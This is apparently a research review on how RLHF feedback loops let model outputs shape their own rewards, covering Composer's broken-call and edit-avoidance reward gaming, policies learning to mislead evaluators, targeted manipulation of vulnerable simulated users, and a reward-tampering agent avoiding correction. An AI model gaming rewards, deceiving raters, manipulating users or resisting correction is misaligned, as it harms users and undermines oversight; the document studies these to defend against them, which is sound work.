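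When the feedback is the user's immediate reaction, the answers to the questions about path, credit and sampling are all yes. If a programmer accepts a faulty suggestion because it looks right, the next update makes similar suggestions more likely.

In Anthropic's weekly process, by contrast, crowdworkers never saw the replies that were rewarded. A reply that misled a crowdworker therefore received no reward, but the next preference model could learn from its label to score similar replies highly.

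Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe an algorithm from Google DeepMind that falls between these two. For each batch of 64 prompts, the policy writes pairs of responses and receives a choice between the two in each pair. The algorithm updates the reward model on these choices and then uses the updated model to score the same responses. This creates a path that the weekly process lacks:

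output → choice → updated reward model → reward for the same output

A response that wins its comparison by misleading the rater can slightly raise its own score before the policy update. One choice by a rater probably has little effect on a reward model with 9 billion parameters, but the effect builds up if similar responses keep winning.

### What happens to answers A, B and C

In the running example, answer C cites an invented source. Training against a frozen reward model gave it a probability of 65%, although no person had judged it. Suppose developers ask raters to compare C with the accurate answer A. They retrain the reward model until it matches the raters' choices, then train a new policy from the original starting point with β = 0.25. The confident, wrong answer B still beats A 60% of the time.

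If raters pick C over A 20% of the time, C's score becomes log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and training multiplies the odds of C over A by exp(−1.39/0.25), or 1/256. If C persuades them and they pick it 80% of the time, its score becomes +1.39 and training multiplies those odds by 256.

| Source of C's score | C's score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen reward model's guess | 1.50 | 11% | 24% | 65% |
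| Raters pick C 20% of the time | −1.39 | 32% | 68% | 0.002% |
| Raters pick C 80% of the time | 1.39 | 15% | 31% | 54% |

In the second row, the new labels have corrected the scorer's error about C but not the raters' own error about B, and B is now twice as common as A. In the third row, the scorer already nearly matched the raters. A score of 1.5 implies that C will beat A 82% of the time, and the raters chose C 80% of the time. Collecting labels from the same raters would only confirm that C is a good answer.

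Small differences in how persuasive C is have large effects. C becomes the most common answer once raters pick it over A more than about 78% of the time. The effects are larger if developers continue from the previous round's policy and measure drift from that policy. C then ends up as 0.2% of answers if raters see through it and 99.2% if they don't.

### How well fresh labels correct a scorer

In a test without the weekly data, Bai and colleagues split their other comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Beyond about 150,000 training samples, the model used to train the policy scored its replies higher than the other model did. This suggests that the policy was exploiting errors specific to the model it trained against.

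The team also had crowdworkers choose between replies from policies trained with and without the weekly data. They clearly preferred the policy trained with it, but that policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the team trained one policy from 44,000 early comparisons and another from a mixture of the same size, with about a third from the weekly collections. Crowdworkers again clearly preferred the policy trained with weekly data.

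This supports fresh labeling, although another third of the mixture came from an earlier method that used a preference model to pick the best of several replies. The test also can't detect errors the crowdworkers shared, because people from the same workforce labeled the training data and judged the results. When Anthropic's researchers labeled a sample themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

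Updating the preference model didn't make it fully accurate. The final version ranked 74% of comparisons correctly on the earliest data but only 67% on the weekly data, where both replies tended to be better and harder to tell apart. During reinforcement learning, the policies' Elo ratings from crowdworkers didn't match the preference models' predictions.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, which separates the scorer's errors from the raters'. The gold model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied labels for 1,000 instructions in each of four rounds, and a 410-million-parameter policy trained against much smaller reward models. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had drifted far enough from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement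 came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth.

Keeping the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest, and restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover after heavy over-optimization, partly because their outputs had become less varied. New labels can correct the scores of outputs the policy still writes, but they provide less information about outputs it has stopped writing.

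Evidence from a commercial product comes from Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, which describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained them to increase user engagement. Its main reward came from a model of trained annotators' preferences, which the team retrained as new data arrived. Each reward model did poorly on the next batch of labels and improved once the team added that batch to its training data:

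| Type of comparison | Accuracy on the next batch | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators judge a reply in a finished conversation | 56–62% | 72–74% |
| Annotators judge replies while chatting | 50–55% | 63–67% |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. Lower accuracy on new labels could mean that the scorer misjudges new kinds of replies, that the annotators' standards have changed, or both. Retraining would raise accuracy in all three cases. Changing standards seem unlikely to be the main cause here, because later reward models predicted the oldest labels about as accurately as earlier models did. Nie and colleagues attribute this to keeping the annotation guidelines mostly unchanged.

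Frequent retraining did not prevent over-optimization. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version higher than its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual win rate of 50 to 65%. But in a test with real users, engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engage, fell by 2.9%. The team decided to keep later versions' win rates below 65%.

The twelfth version also used far more emojis, and the team responded by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of data. The policy's outputs had thus affected, through the developers, how people would judge later ones. This influence helped to correct a fault, though emojis may not explain the drop in engagement, because the eleventh version had also used many and had raised engagement depth by 18.2%.

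### Ten times fewer labels

The Google DeepMind work by Asghari and colleagues shows how much faster a policy can learn when its feedback keeps up with it. They trained 9-billion-parameter Gemma models with four algorithms:

- **Offline:** The starting policy writes all the responses. The algorithm then trains a reward model and optimizes the policy against it.
- **Periodic:** After every 25,600 choices, the algorithm retrains the reward model and policy, and the new policy writes the next responses.
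- **Online:** The algorithm updates both after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed:** This is the online algorithm with a rule that selects the pairs whose labels should be most informative.

The information-directed algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match the win rate that the offline algorithm reached with 200,000. In earlier versions of the online algorithms, performance collapsed after a certain amount of training. Adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented this.

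A simulator, not people, made all of these choices. It was a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, it calculated the Bradley-Terry probability that one response would win, then picked that response with that probability. It also calculated the win rates in the final tests. The tenfold saving therefore measures how quickly a policy can learn the preferences of a fixed model that doesn't tire, change its standards or become easier to persuade.

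The paper's larger claim, that 1 million choices would raise the win rate as much as 1 billion offline ones, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each algorithm's win rate, where n is the number of choices, and extended both curves. The experiments had only 200,000 training prompts, so they extended the offline curve about 5,000-fold.

Even the measured saving would be valuable if it held with human raters. But an algorithm that learns more from each label also learns more from mistaken labels. This one would update about 310 times in its first 20,000 choices, compared with about five times in Anthropic's weekly process. If people replaced the simulator, an output that misled them could affect the reward model almost immediately, and they would judge new outputs after each update.

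### Which pairs people see

Raters can correct a score only if they see the relevant output. In the running example, the number of comparisons between C and another answer depends on which policies write the two outputs in each pair. The table uses the frozen-scorer policies from the previous section, with β = 0.25 in the first column of results and β = 0.1 in the second.

| Who writes the pair | Pairs comparing C with another answer, C at 65% | The same, C at 99.9% |
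|---|---|---|
| Starting policy writes both | 2% | 2% |
| Current policy writes both | 46% | 0.1% |
| One each | 65% | 99% |

Sampling both outputs from the current policy works well at first but fails once the policy writes almost nothing except C, because raters then compare C with C and can't say that A is better. This is one reason Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once.

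Li and Yan prove that even algorithms designed to explore can get stuck in this way. In their example, one of three answers is worth 1 and the other two are worth 0. The starting policy gives all three the same probability, and each round adds one comparison between two outputs from the current policy. The algorithm has at least a 16% chance of missing the good answer at the start and then continuing to compare the two bad ones. In that case, it stays at least half a point below the best achievable objective for up to exp(R/β)/2 rounds, where R is the highest score the reward model can give. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds.

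When raters compare each new output with one from a starting policy that mostly gives bad answers, the new output almost always wins, so the labels don't show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan instead compare outputs from the current and previous policies, so the standard of comparison rises during training. They prove that with this method the total shortfall over T rounds grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to the square root of T when β is small. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks toward zero. The proof covers a simplified setting with no prompts and a finite set of answers.

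The information-directed algorithm selects pairs of responses by the reward model's uncertainty. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model each predict which response would be preferred in every possible pair. The algorithm selects the pair where these predictions vary most for rating. For a prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

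This rule reduces the number of labels needed, but it depends on the reward model being unsure where it is wrong. If all 100 networks confidently overrated C, the algorithm would be unlikely to send it to raters. The rule chooses only among responses the policy wrote, so the policy has some influence over what raters see. The update gives the policy no credit for this influence, just as it gives none for the policy's effect on later scorers.

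Meta's team took its training prompts from users' conversations with earlier versions of its model, so a model's replies also helped shape the prompts its successors trained on. In a test with users, training on prompts from the latest version's conversations led to 10.6% more engagement depth than training on prompts from older versions' conversations.

### Ratings that never count

After people react to an output, developers still decide whether to use that reaction in training. A rule that discards some cases can act as a reward even if nobody intended it to.

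*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cursor trains Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands for a user. Cursor releases a version to its users, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests the result. Cursor can release an improved version as often as every five hours. In one comparison with users, Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

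Composer makes tool calls, which are written requests to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it could not receive a negative reward for a discarded example.

This can happen without any plan on the model's part, as some invented figures show. Suppose a successful attempt earns +1 and a failed one −1. On a task where Composer succeeds 30% of the time, a valid attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A discarded attempt contributes nothing to the update, which has the same effect as a reward of 0. Since 0 is better than −0.4, training makes broken calls more likely. On a task with a 70% success rate, a valid attempt averages +0.4, so training makes broken calls less likely. This assumes that training measures rewards against zero or an average over many tasks,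 and not only against other valid attempts at the same task.

In the causal diagram, the output affects the selection step, which determines the reward that counts. The first broken calls are ordinary errors, but the update reinforces them when they avoid a bad reward. Composer didn't have to influence any user's opinion or alter the rule, so this is closer to reward gaming than to feedback tampering. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

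A second case was harder to spot because the behavior, asking clarifying questions, is often useful. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a possible penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Composer learned to put off such edits, and the share of replies containing edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Tab can also avoid a penalty by holding back, since showing nothing earns 0, but its designers wanted this and chose the point at which it should happen.

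Jackson and colleagues argue that live users also make reward hacking harder, because people trying to get work done will complain when a model cheats, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as a broken command. Live users offer less protection against code that looks correct and fails months later, because their first reaction to it may be favorable.

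A selection rule can supply the entire reward. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) consider a model whose users share its good outputs online, where developers later collect them as training data for its successor. They prove that fine-tuning on only the accepted outputs moves the model in the same direction as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for accepted outputs and 0 for the rest. This is because REINFORCE multiplies each output's contribution to the update by its reward, so rejected outputs contribute nothing and the model learns to imitate the accepted ones, as in ordinary fine-tuning.

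Corrêa and colleagues tested this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with 1,000 planning problems in each of three domains. A program stood in for users, keeping only valid plans and preferring shorter ones. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many problems as at the start in two domains and five times as many in the third. The program's choices acted as a hidden reward, which was a good one because the program checked the plans correctly. Corrêa and colleagues warn that real users' choices would also act as a reward, but one that nobody has written down and that could work against safety training.

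Discarding outputs had opposite effects in these two cases. When a model trains only on accepted outputs, 0 is the worst possible result, so discarding an output discourages it. Composer could receive a reward below 0 for a valid attempt, and having the attempt discarded was then the better result. Predicting what a selection rule will encourage therefore requires knowing the rewards for the remaining outputs.

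Some selection rules make little difference. In one experiment, Meta's team had three annotators judge each comparison. Reward models trained only on comparisons where all three agreed were 70.9% accurate on new unanimous comparisons. Those trained on all the comparisons, with one label chosen at random for each, were 71.0% accurate on the same test.

### When the benefit comes a round later

An output can affect later ratings by changing the rater, but this takes at least one round, so its effect on training depends on how many rounds of rewards the algorithm counts. Suppose raters give outputs absolute scores, which are used as rewards. A flattering style lowers an output's own score by 0.1 points because raters find it slightly annoying. But it also leaves them in a better mood, which raises the scores they give in the next round by 0.5.

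| Rewards credited to the style | Net effect |
|---|---|
| Current round only | −0.1 |
| Both rounds | −0.1 + 0.5 = +0.4 |

With β = 0.25, the best policy under the first rule reduces the odds of the flattering style by a third, while the best policy under the second multiplies them by about five. An algorithm that gives later rewards less weight still favors the style if it counts them at more than a fifth of their full value.

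Pairwise comparisons change this result. If a rater becomes more generous toward everything, both outputs in the next comparison gain 0.5 and the gap between them stays the same, just as adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't affect win rates. The style's only remaining effect is its 0.1 penalty, however many rounds count.

A change in raters' taste doesn't cancel out when they compare outputs. Suppose that exposure to flattery makes raters like it more, which adds 0.5 to the scores of flattering outputs only. A flattering output wins 47.5% of comparisons against an otherwise equal output in the first round and about 60% in the second. Even an algorithm that counts only the current round then favors flattery, because it responds to the raters' new taste, although it never gave any output credit for changing that taste.

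Choosing among whole versions of a model can favor those that produce these delayed effects, even if the training algorithm doesn't. Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simulated news service where reading about a topic always increased a user's interest in it. When they added an outer loop that repeatedly copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders, predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The simulation assumed that articles influence readers, so the experiment shows only how selection can amplify that influence.

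In Meta's process, reinforcement learning optimizes one reply at a time and gives it no credit for the user's later behavior. But the team also compared versions and training methods in tests that followed users for seven days, long enough for early replies to affect how much users came back. A style that gets low scores from the reward model could therefore become less common during training and still help a version win the seven-day test.

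## Do model outputs actually mislead raters or shift their judgments?

Outputs from a trained model can persuade people to accept wrong answers, and what people see before or during rating can change their labels. It is less clear how often ordinary preference training has these effects. The best-known experiment had flaws that probably inflated its result, and most experiments on raters' standards tested influences that researchers chose. None of the studies below followed real raters over several rounds of training to see whether a policy's earlier outputs changed how the raters judged its later ones.

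### Raters the policy never met

A policy can learn to mislead people whose ratings were not used to train it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained policies against frozen rewards, then recruited new people to judge the outputs.

In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and wrote an argument for its choice. The team trained it in separate runs against two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena.

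In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote short programs. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation among the verdicts themselves.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had the passage and three minutes to judge each answer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than most people can read in that time. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after the training, and they earned more for correct judgments.

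| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, evaluators more often accepted wrong outputs as correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, this false positive rate rose by up to 24.1 points in reading and by 18.3 points in programming, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the readers made more errors than they would have by tossing a coin.

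Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the extra errors. The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors when judging the model's outputs after it was trained.

The evaluators' explanations suggest how the outputs misled them. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, as answer C in the running example makes up a source, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

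These evaluators' judgments did not affect the reward, so the policy gained nothing by misleading them. Their mistakes were a side effect of training against scorers open to the same kinds of persuasion. If the team had used the evaluators' judgments as fresh training labels, it would have labeled 65 to 70% of these wrong answers as correct.

As a check, the team also trained models using true correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards.

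### A critique and a corrected rerun

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reading task had been close to impossible because the program cut each story to 482 tokens before showing it to the policy. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified about 86 to 88% as lacking enough information to answer the questions.

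The reward models were given none of the story, so they could score how plausible an argument sounded but had little basis for assessing whether it was true. A table in the original paper omits the passage from their inputs. But it also omits the passage from the inputs of the policy, which was given the shortened story, so readers could easily have missed the problem.

These faults encourage bluffing, because a policy that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a guess, and a scorer without access to the story will reward it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code with the general reward model, the training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. The policy also settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

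They then gave both the policy and the scorer the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. In the original experiment, the reward had risen while accuracy fell from about 52% to 50%.

A further test kept the newer model and the other changes but removed the story text again. Accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy falls did not return. The critique's summary attributes that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this test suggests that the older model or the way it was prompted also contributed.

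The original team defended the missing text as realistic, arguing that people with little time can't check a long article and that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other information. The evaluators in the original study also had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the people they were meant to stand in for. The original team has since stood by its claim that the misleading behavior was unintended, but accepts that people can disagree about what counts as unintended.

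The people in the study accepted more wrong answers from the trained policies, which shows what can happen when a scorer can't check the facts. The size of the effect is a poor guide to what would happen in training where the scorer can check them.

The critics did not rerun the other two set-ups. The task-specific reward model also had no access to the story, so its result is open to the same doubt. The programming result is more reliable because its reward came from running real tests, although easy ones. However, about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, and a 384-token cap on its programs may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

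The rerun also involved no human evaluators. At 72% accuracy, 28% of the answers were wrong, and nobody has measured whether these had become more convincing. If the false positive rate had risen as much as in the original experiment, from 46.7% to 70.2%, evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer on about 20% of questions after training (0.28 × 0.702), compared with 24% before (0.51 × 0.467). Training could therefore make a policy's wrong answers more persuasive while reducing how often evaluators accept wrong ones.

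### Raters who see a model's suggestions

Raters often follow a model's opinion when they can see it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers in a preregistered experiment, for which the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. In the main part, workers read 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York and marked which of 20 themes each contained. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

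Some workers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text with a disclosure that they came from AI, or as highlighted options in the form.

| Measure | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five workers also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five workers also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's measured accuracy (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

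F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model suggests labels people reject or misses labels they choose. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, so its score rose only because the workers' answers had moved toward its labels. The suggestions also changed the apparent findings about vaccination. Workers without suggestions found 4 excerpts in which people based their decisions on data, while those who saw text suggestions found 19.

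The workers were still paying attention. They took at least as long with suggestions as without, and they failed simple comprehension checks about as often. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not remove the effect.

It is harder to tell whether the suggestions misled anyone, because the themes are open to interpretation and the experiment had no independent record of the right labels. Some suggestions may have helped workers notice themes they had overlooked. Schroeder and colleagues note that specialists might resist suggestions more than crowdworkers did.

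The experiment demonstrates most of a path that could matter in training:

model's suggestion → rater's judgment → label → model's measured quality

If developers used that measured quality as a reward, a model could earn a higher reward by making its suggestions more persuasive. Raters who compare two answers don't normally see a suggested verdict, but an answer can contain one, for example by stating that experts have confirmed the answer is correct.

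### What raters expect and what they are asked

Raters' labels also depend on what they believe the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver but worse for one that sometimes swerves, so a rater's choice should depend on how well they expect the car to drive.

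To test whether such beliefs affect labels, they showed one group a video of a simulated car driving safely and another group one of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal.

People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more often than people who had seen safe driving (p = 0.015, Cliff's delta = 0.31). This effect size means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is more likely to be the more cautious, by 31 percentage points. Neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video.

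The result warrants some caution. Attention checks and other filters left 146 of the 259 participants, and the team then randomly removed 8 more to get three equal groups of 46. It also counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues showed that raters' mistaken beliefs about an agent's control over its moves can lead to worse policies. Simulated raters labeled paths for the agent. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels from raters who expected perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for raters who knew about the random moves. When the agent had perfect control, labels from raters who wrongly expected frequent random moves reduced the return from 7.92 to 3.47.

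This gives developers a reason to let raters see the policy's current behavior. Fresh human labeling does so automatically, which can make raters' expectations more accurate but can also let the policy influence them. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish informing raters from manipulating them by whether the examples are representative, so showing an unfiltered sample of the policy's behavior counts as informing and hiding its failures counts as manipulation.

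Labels can also change when people's goals and beliefs about the model stay the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of short routes. A person might prefer the route that has collected more points so far or the one that reflects better decisions. The team tried to steer people toward one of these standards in three ways:

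- **Displayed figures:** People saw each route's points, or a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones. Both displays shifted labels toward the displayed standard (p < 0.01, with 39 to 43 people per group).
- **Training:** People learned to calculate one of the two measures and practiced using it. Both kinds of training worked in the same game (p < 0.01, with 10 people per group). In a new game, only training on points had a significant effect.
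- **Question wording:** Some people answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" This shifted labels slightly toward points (p < 0.05, with 9 people per group). A question about better decision-making had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to encourage one standard significantly shifted labels toward a different one, so researchers can't always predict the effect of their wording. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the standards they studied differ mainly when people judge a sequence of decisions. Most preference training for language models treats a whole answer as one decision, so the effects may not be the same size there.

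Researchers, not a policy in training, chose nearly all the influences in these experiments. The table's last column lists what a policy might do through its outputs, but none of the experiments tested these possibilities.

| Influence on raters | Who chose it | What a policy's outputs might do |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested labels | Researchers showed them, but a language model wrote them | Include a verdict on the answer |
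| Video of safe or unsafe driving | Researchers | Show strengths or weaknesses in earlier outputs |
| Figures next to each option | Researchers | Include figures that favor the answer |
| Training in a standard | Researchers | Present one quality repeatedly as the mark of a good answer |
| Wording of the question | Researchers | Tell raters what to look for, without changing the question itself |

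The experiments therefore support the claim that a rater's state affects the label. They provide less evidence that a policy's outputs affect the rater's state, and none that training would find outputs that use that effect.

### A simulation with a vulnerable 2%

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training would produce such outputs when language models played the users. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from its latest conversations. In one scenario, users asked a chatbot therapist about urges such as drug use. Most rated sound advice higher, but a vulnerable minority rated encouragement to act on the urges higher. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage them while advising the others appropriately.

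A rare vulnerability can have this effect because a policy can respond differently to different prompts. Suppose that encouragement earns +1 from 2 users in 100 and −1 from the other 98. A policy that encouraged everyone would earn −0.96 on average, so training would make encouragement less likely. A policy that can identify the two vulnerable users from what they write can encourage only them, earning +1 from each and avoiding the penalty from the rest. In the experiments, the users' messages contained clues to their character, and the result held even when the clues didn't say outright that the vulnerable users were gullible.

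Paid raters are harder to target because a policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its output. It can learn what persuades raters on average but can't adapt to each one. Williams and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when raters chat with the model themselves, as the crowdworkers in Anthropic's weekly process did, because their messages can reveal something about them.

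The experiment shows that a simple training method can discover targeted manipulation when the feedback rewards it. It doesn't show how many real users would reward it, since the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users vulnerable. Harmful behavior did not increase much when they trained over conversations of up to 10 steps instead of one or two, but the training was unstable, so this is weak evidence of what a better method would learn.

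### Raters' working conditions

A rater's state can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stressful work, especially long exposure to distressing material, could make raters favor answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, and they have no direct evidence that strain has changed preference labels.

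They use a simple model to show why such a change would matter. If a share f of labels comes from raters in an altered state, and that state raises the chance of preferring a comforting answer by δ, the overall chance rises by f · δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove this bias, because averaging doesn't cancel errors that all favor the same kind of answer.

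A shift from 50% to 53% widens the score gap between the answers by log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. With the running example's drift penalty of β = 0.25, this multiplies the best policy's odds of giving the comforting answer by about 1.6.

Shared conditions can also make a dataset less informative than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and judgments within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters (1,000 / (1 + 199 × 0.1)). The correlation makes the average bias harder to measure but doesn't change it. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters.

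Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions. The most direct is that a rater's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to distressing content. To test it, researchers would need companies' records of what each rater saw and when. The other four concern the behavior of trained models:

- Comforting language should increase most on prompts about distress and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
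- Models trained with different groups of raters should differ most on prompts about trauma.
- Affected models should spend more of an answer validating feelings before suggesting what to do.
- On prompts that fall between a safety refusal and emotional support, they should offer support more often.

Outsiders can look for these patterns in public models, but finding them would be weak evidence for the hypothesis because, as the paper acknowledges, a company might have trained a model to be comforting on purpose.

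In the hypothesis, working conditions affect the rater's state. A policy would influence that state only if its own outputs contributed to those conditions, for instance by exposing raters to distressing text. Even if they don't, each round of fresh labeling can pass the effects of the conditions on to the policy.

### Slow and fast persuasion

Experiments on political persuasion give some idea of how much a chatbot's text can change people's views over time. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

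Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which corresponds to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, which corresponds to 21 percentage points.

The difference probably comes less from openness itself than from focus, since an open conversation concentrates on one topic, while the covert chatbot had to wait for users to raise it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of 60 British policy issues, people were harder to persuade when they knew a chatbot intended to persuade them.

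The effects of open persuasion also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports an effect of 12.9 points immediately after a conversation but only 1.9 points when researchers recontacted the same people.

In fresh labeling, an output only has to persuade a rater until they record its label, so the immediate effect is the better guide to its influence on that label. The output can change how the rater judges outputs in the next round only if the effect lasts.

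Preference training can turn small shifts in labels into larger changes in a policy. Suppose that raters were evenly split between two answers and that their preference moved by as much as the political views did. With β = 0.25, the best policy's odds of giving the favored answer would change as follows:

| Shift | Source of the figure | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | × 1.2 |
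| 1.9 points | Open persuasion, at the later contact | × 1.4 |
| 12.9 points | Open persuasion, immediately afterward | × 8 |
| 21 points | One open conversation in the eight-week study | × 36 |

The table shows only how training would amplify shifts of these sizes, and the actual shifts in raters' judgments may be larger or smaller. People may hold political views more firmly than their standards for a good answer, such as how much hedging they like. Raters may also see hundreds of outputs with the same style, while a political topic may seldom come up in ordinary conversation. Both differences could make raters' standards easier to shift than political views.

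Other differences, however, suggest a weaker effect on raters. The covert chatbot had instructions to argue for a particular view, whereas a policy in training has to produce an influential style by chance. Raters usually have written guidelines, and checking answers for errors is part of their job.

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments overstate the political risk because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That argument applies less to preference training, where raters have to read the outputs of the model being trained.

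A more direct test would randomly assign raters to spend several weeks judging outputs from either a more flattering policy or a less flattering one. All the raters would then judge the same new comparisons. If those who had judged the more flattering policy chose flattering answers more often, the difference would measure how much a policy's outputs can change its raters' standards.

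## Which changes to training close a path to the feedback, and what do they cost?

Developers can stop training from reinforcing an influence on the feedback by removing an arrow from the causal diagram, or by leaving the arrow in place and giving outputs no credit for effects that pass along it. Most published remedies come from research on agents that act over many steps, and they work best against agents that interfere with equipment or try to change their own future objective. Persuasive answers are harder to deal with, because raters have to read an answer to judge it. Developers can block that influence by keeping the policy's outputs away from raters, but then the raters can't correct a faulty scorer.

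### Judging the future by the current reward function

An agent that expects its reward function to change could try to change it into one that is easier to satisfy. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues analyze a remedy called current-reward-function optimization. At each step k, the agent scores all the possible futures it considers with the reward function it has at that step. It maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ), while an ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the world and Θₜ is the reward function's parameters at time t. Changing a later reward function doesn't directly raise the first sum, and the current function was already in place before the agent acted.

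The later reward functions still determine how the agent will act once they take effect. An agent that anticipates this expects its future self to pursue something else, so it has a reason to preserve its current reward function. In the grid world described earlier, the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks, and meeting the user corrects it. This agent therefore avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent can instead plan as if it would follow the current function forever. It then has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the tiles that switch the rewards, and it ends up collecting diamonds, as intended.

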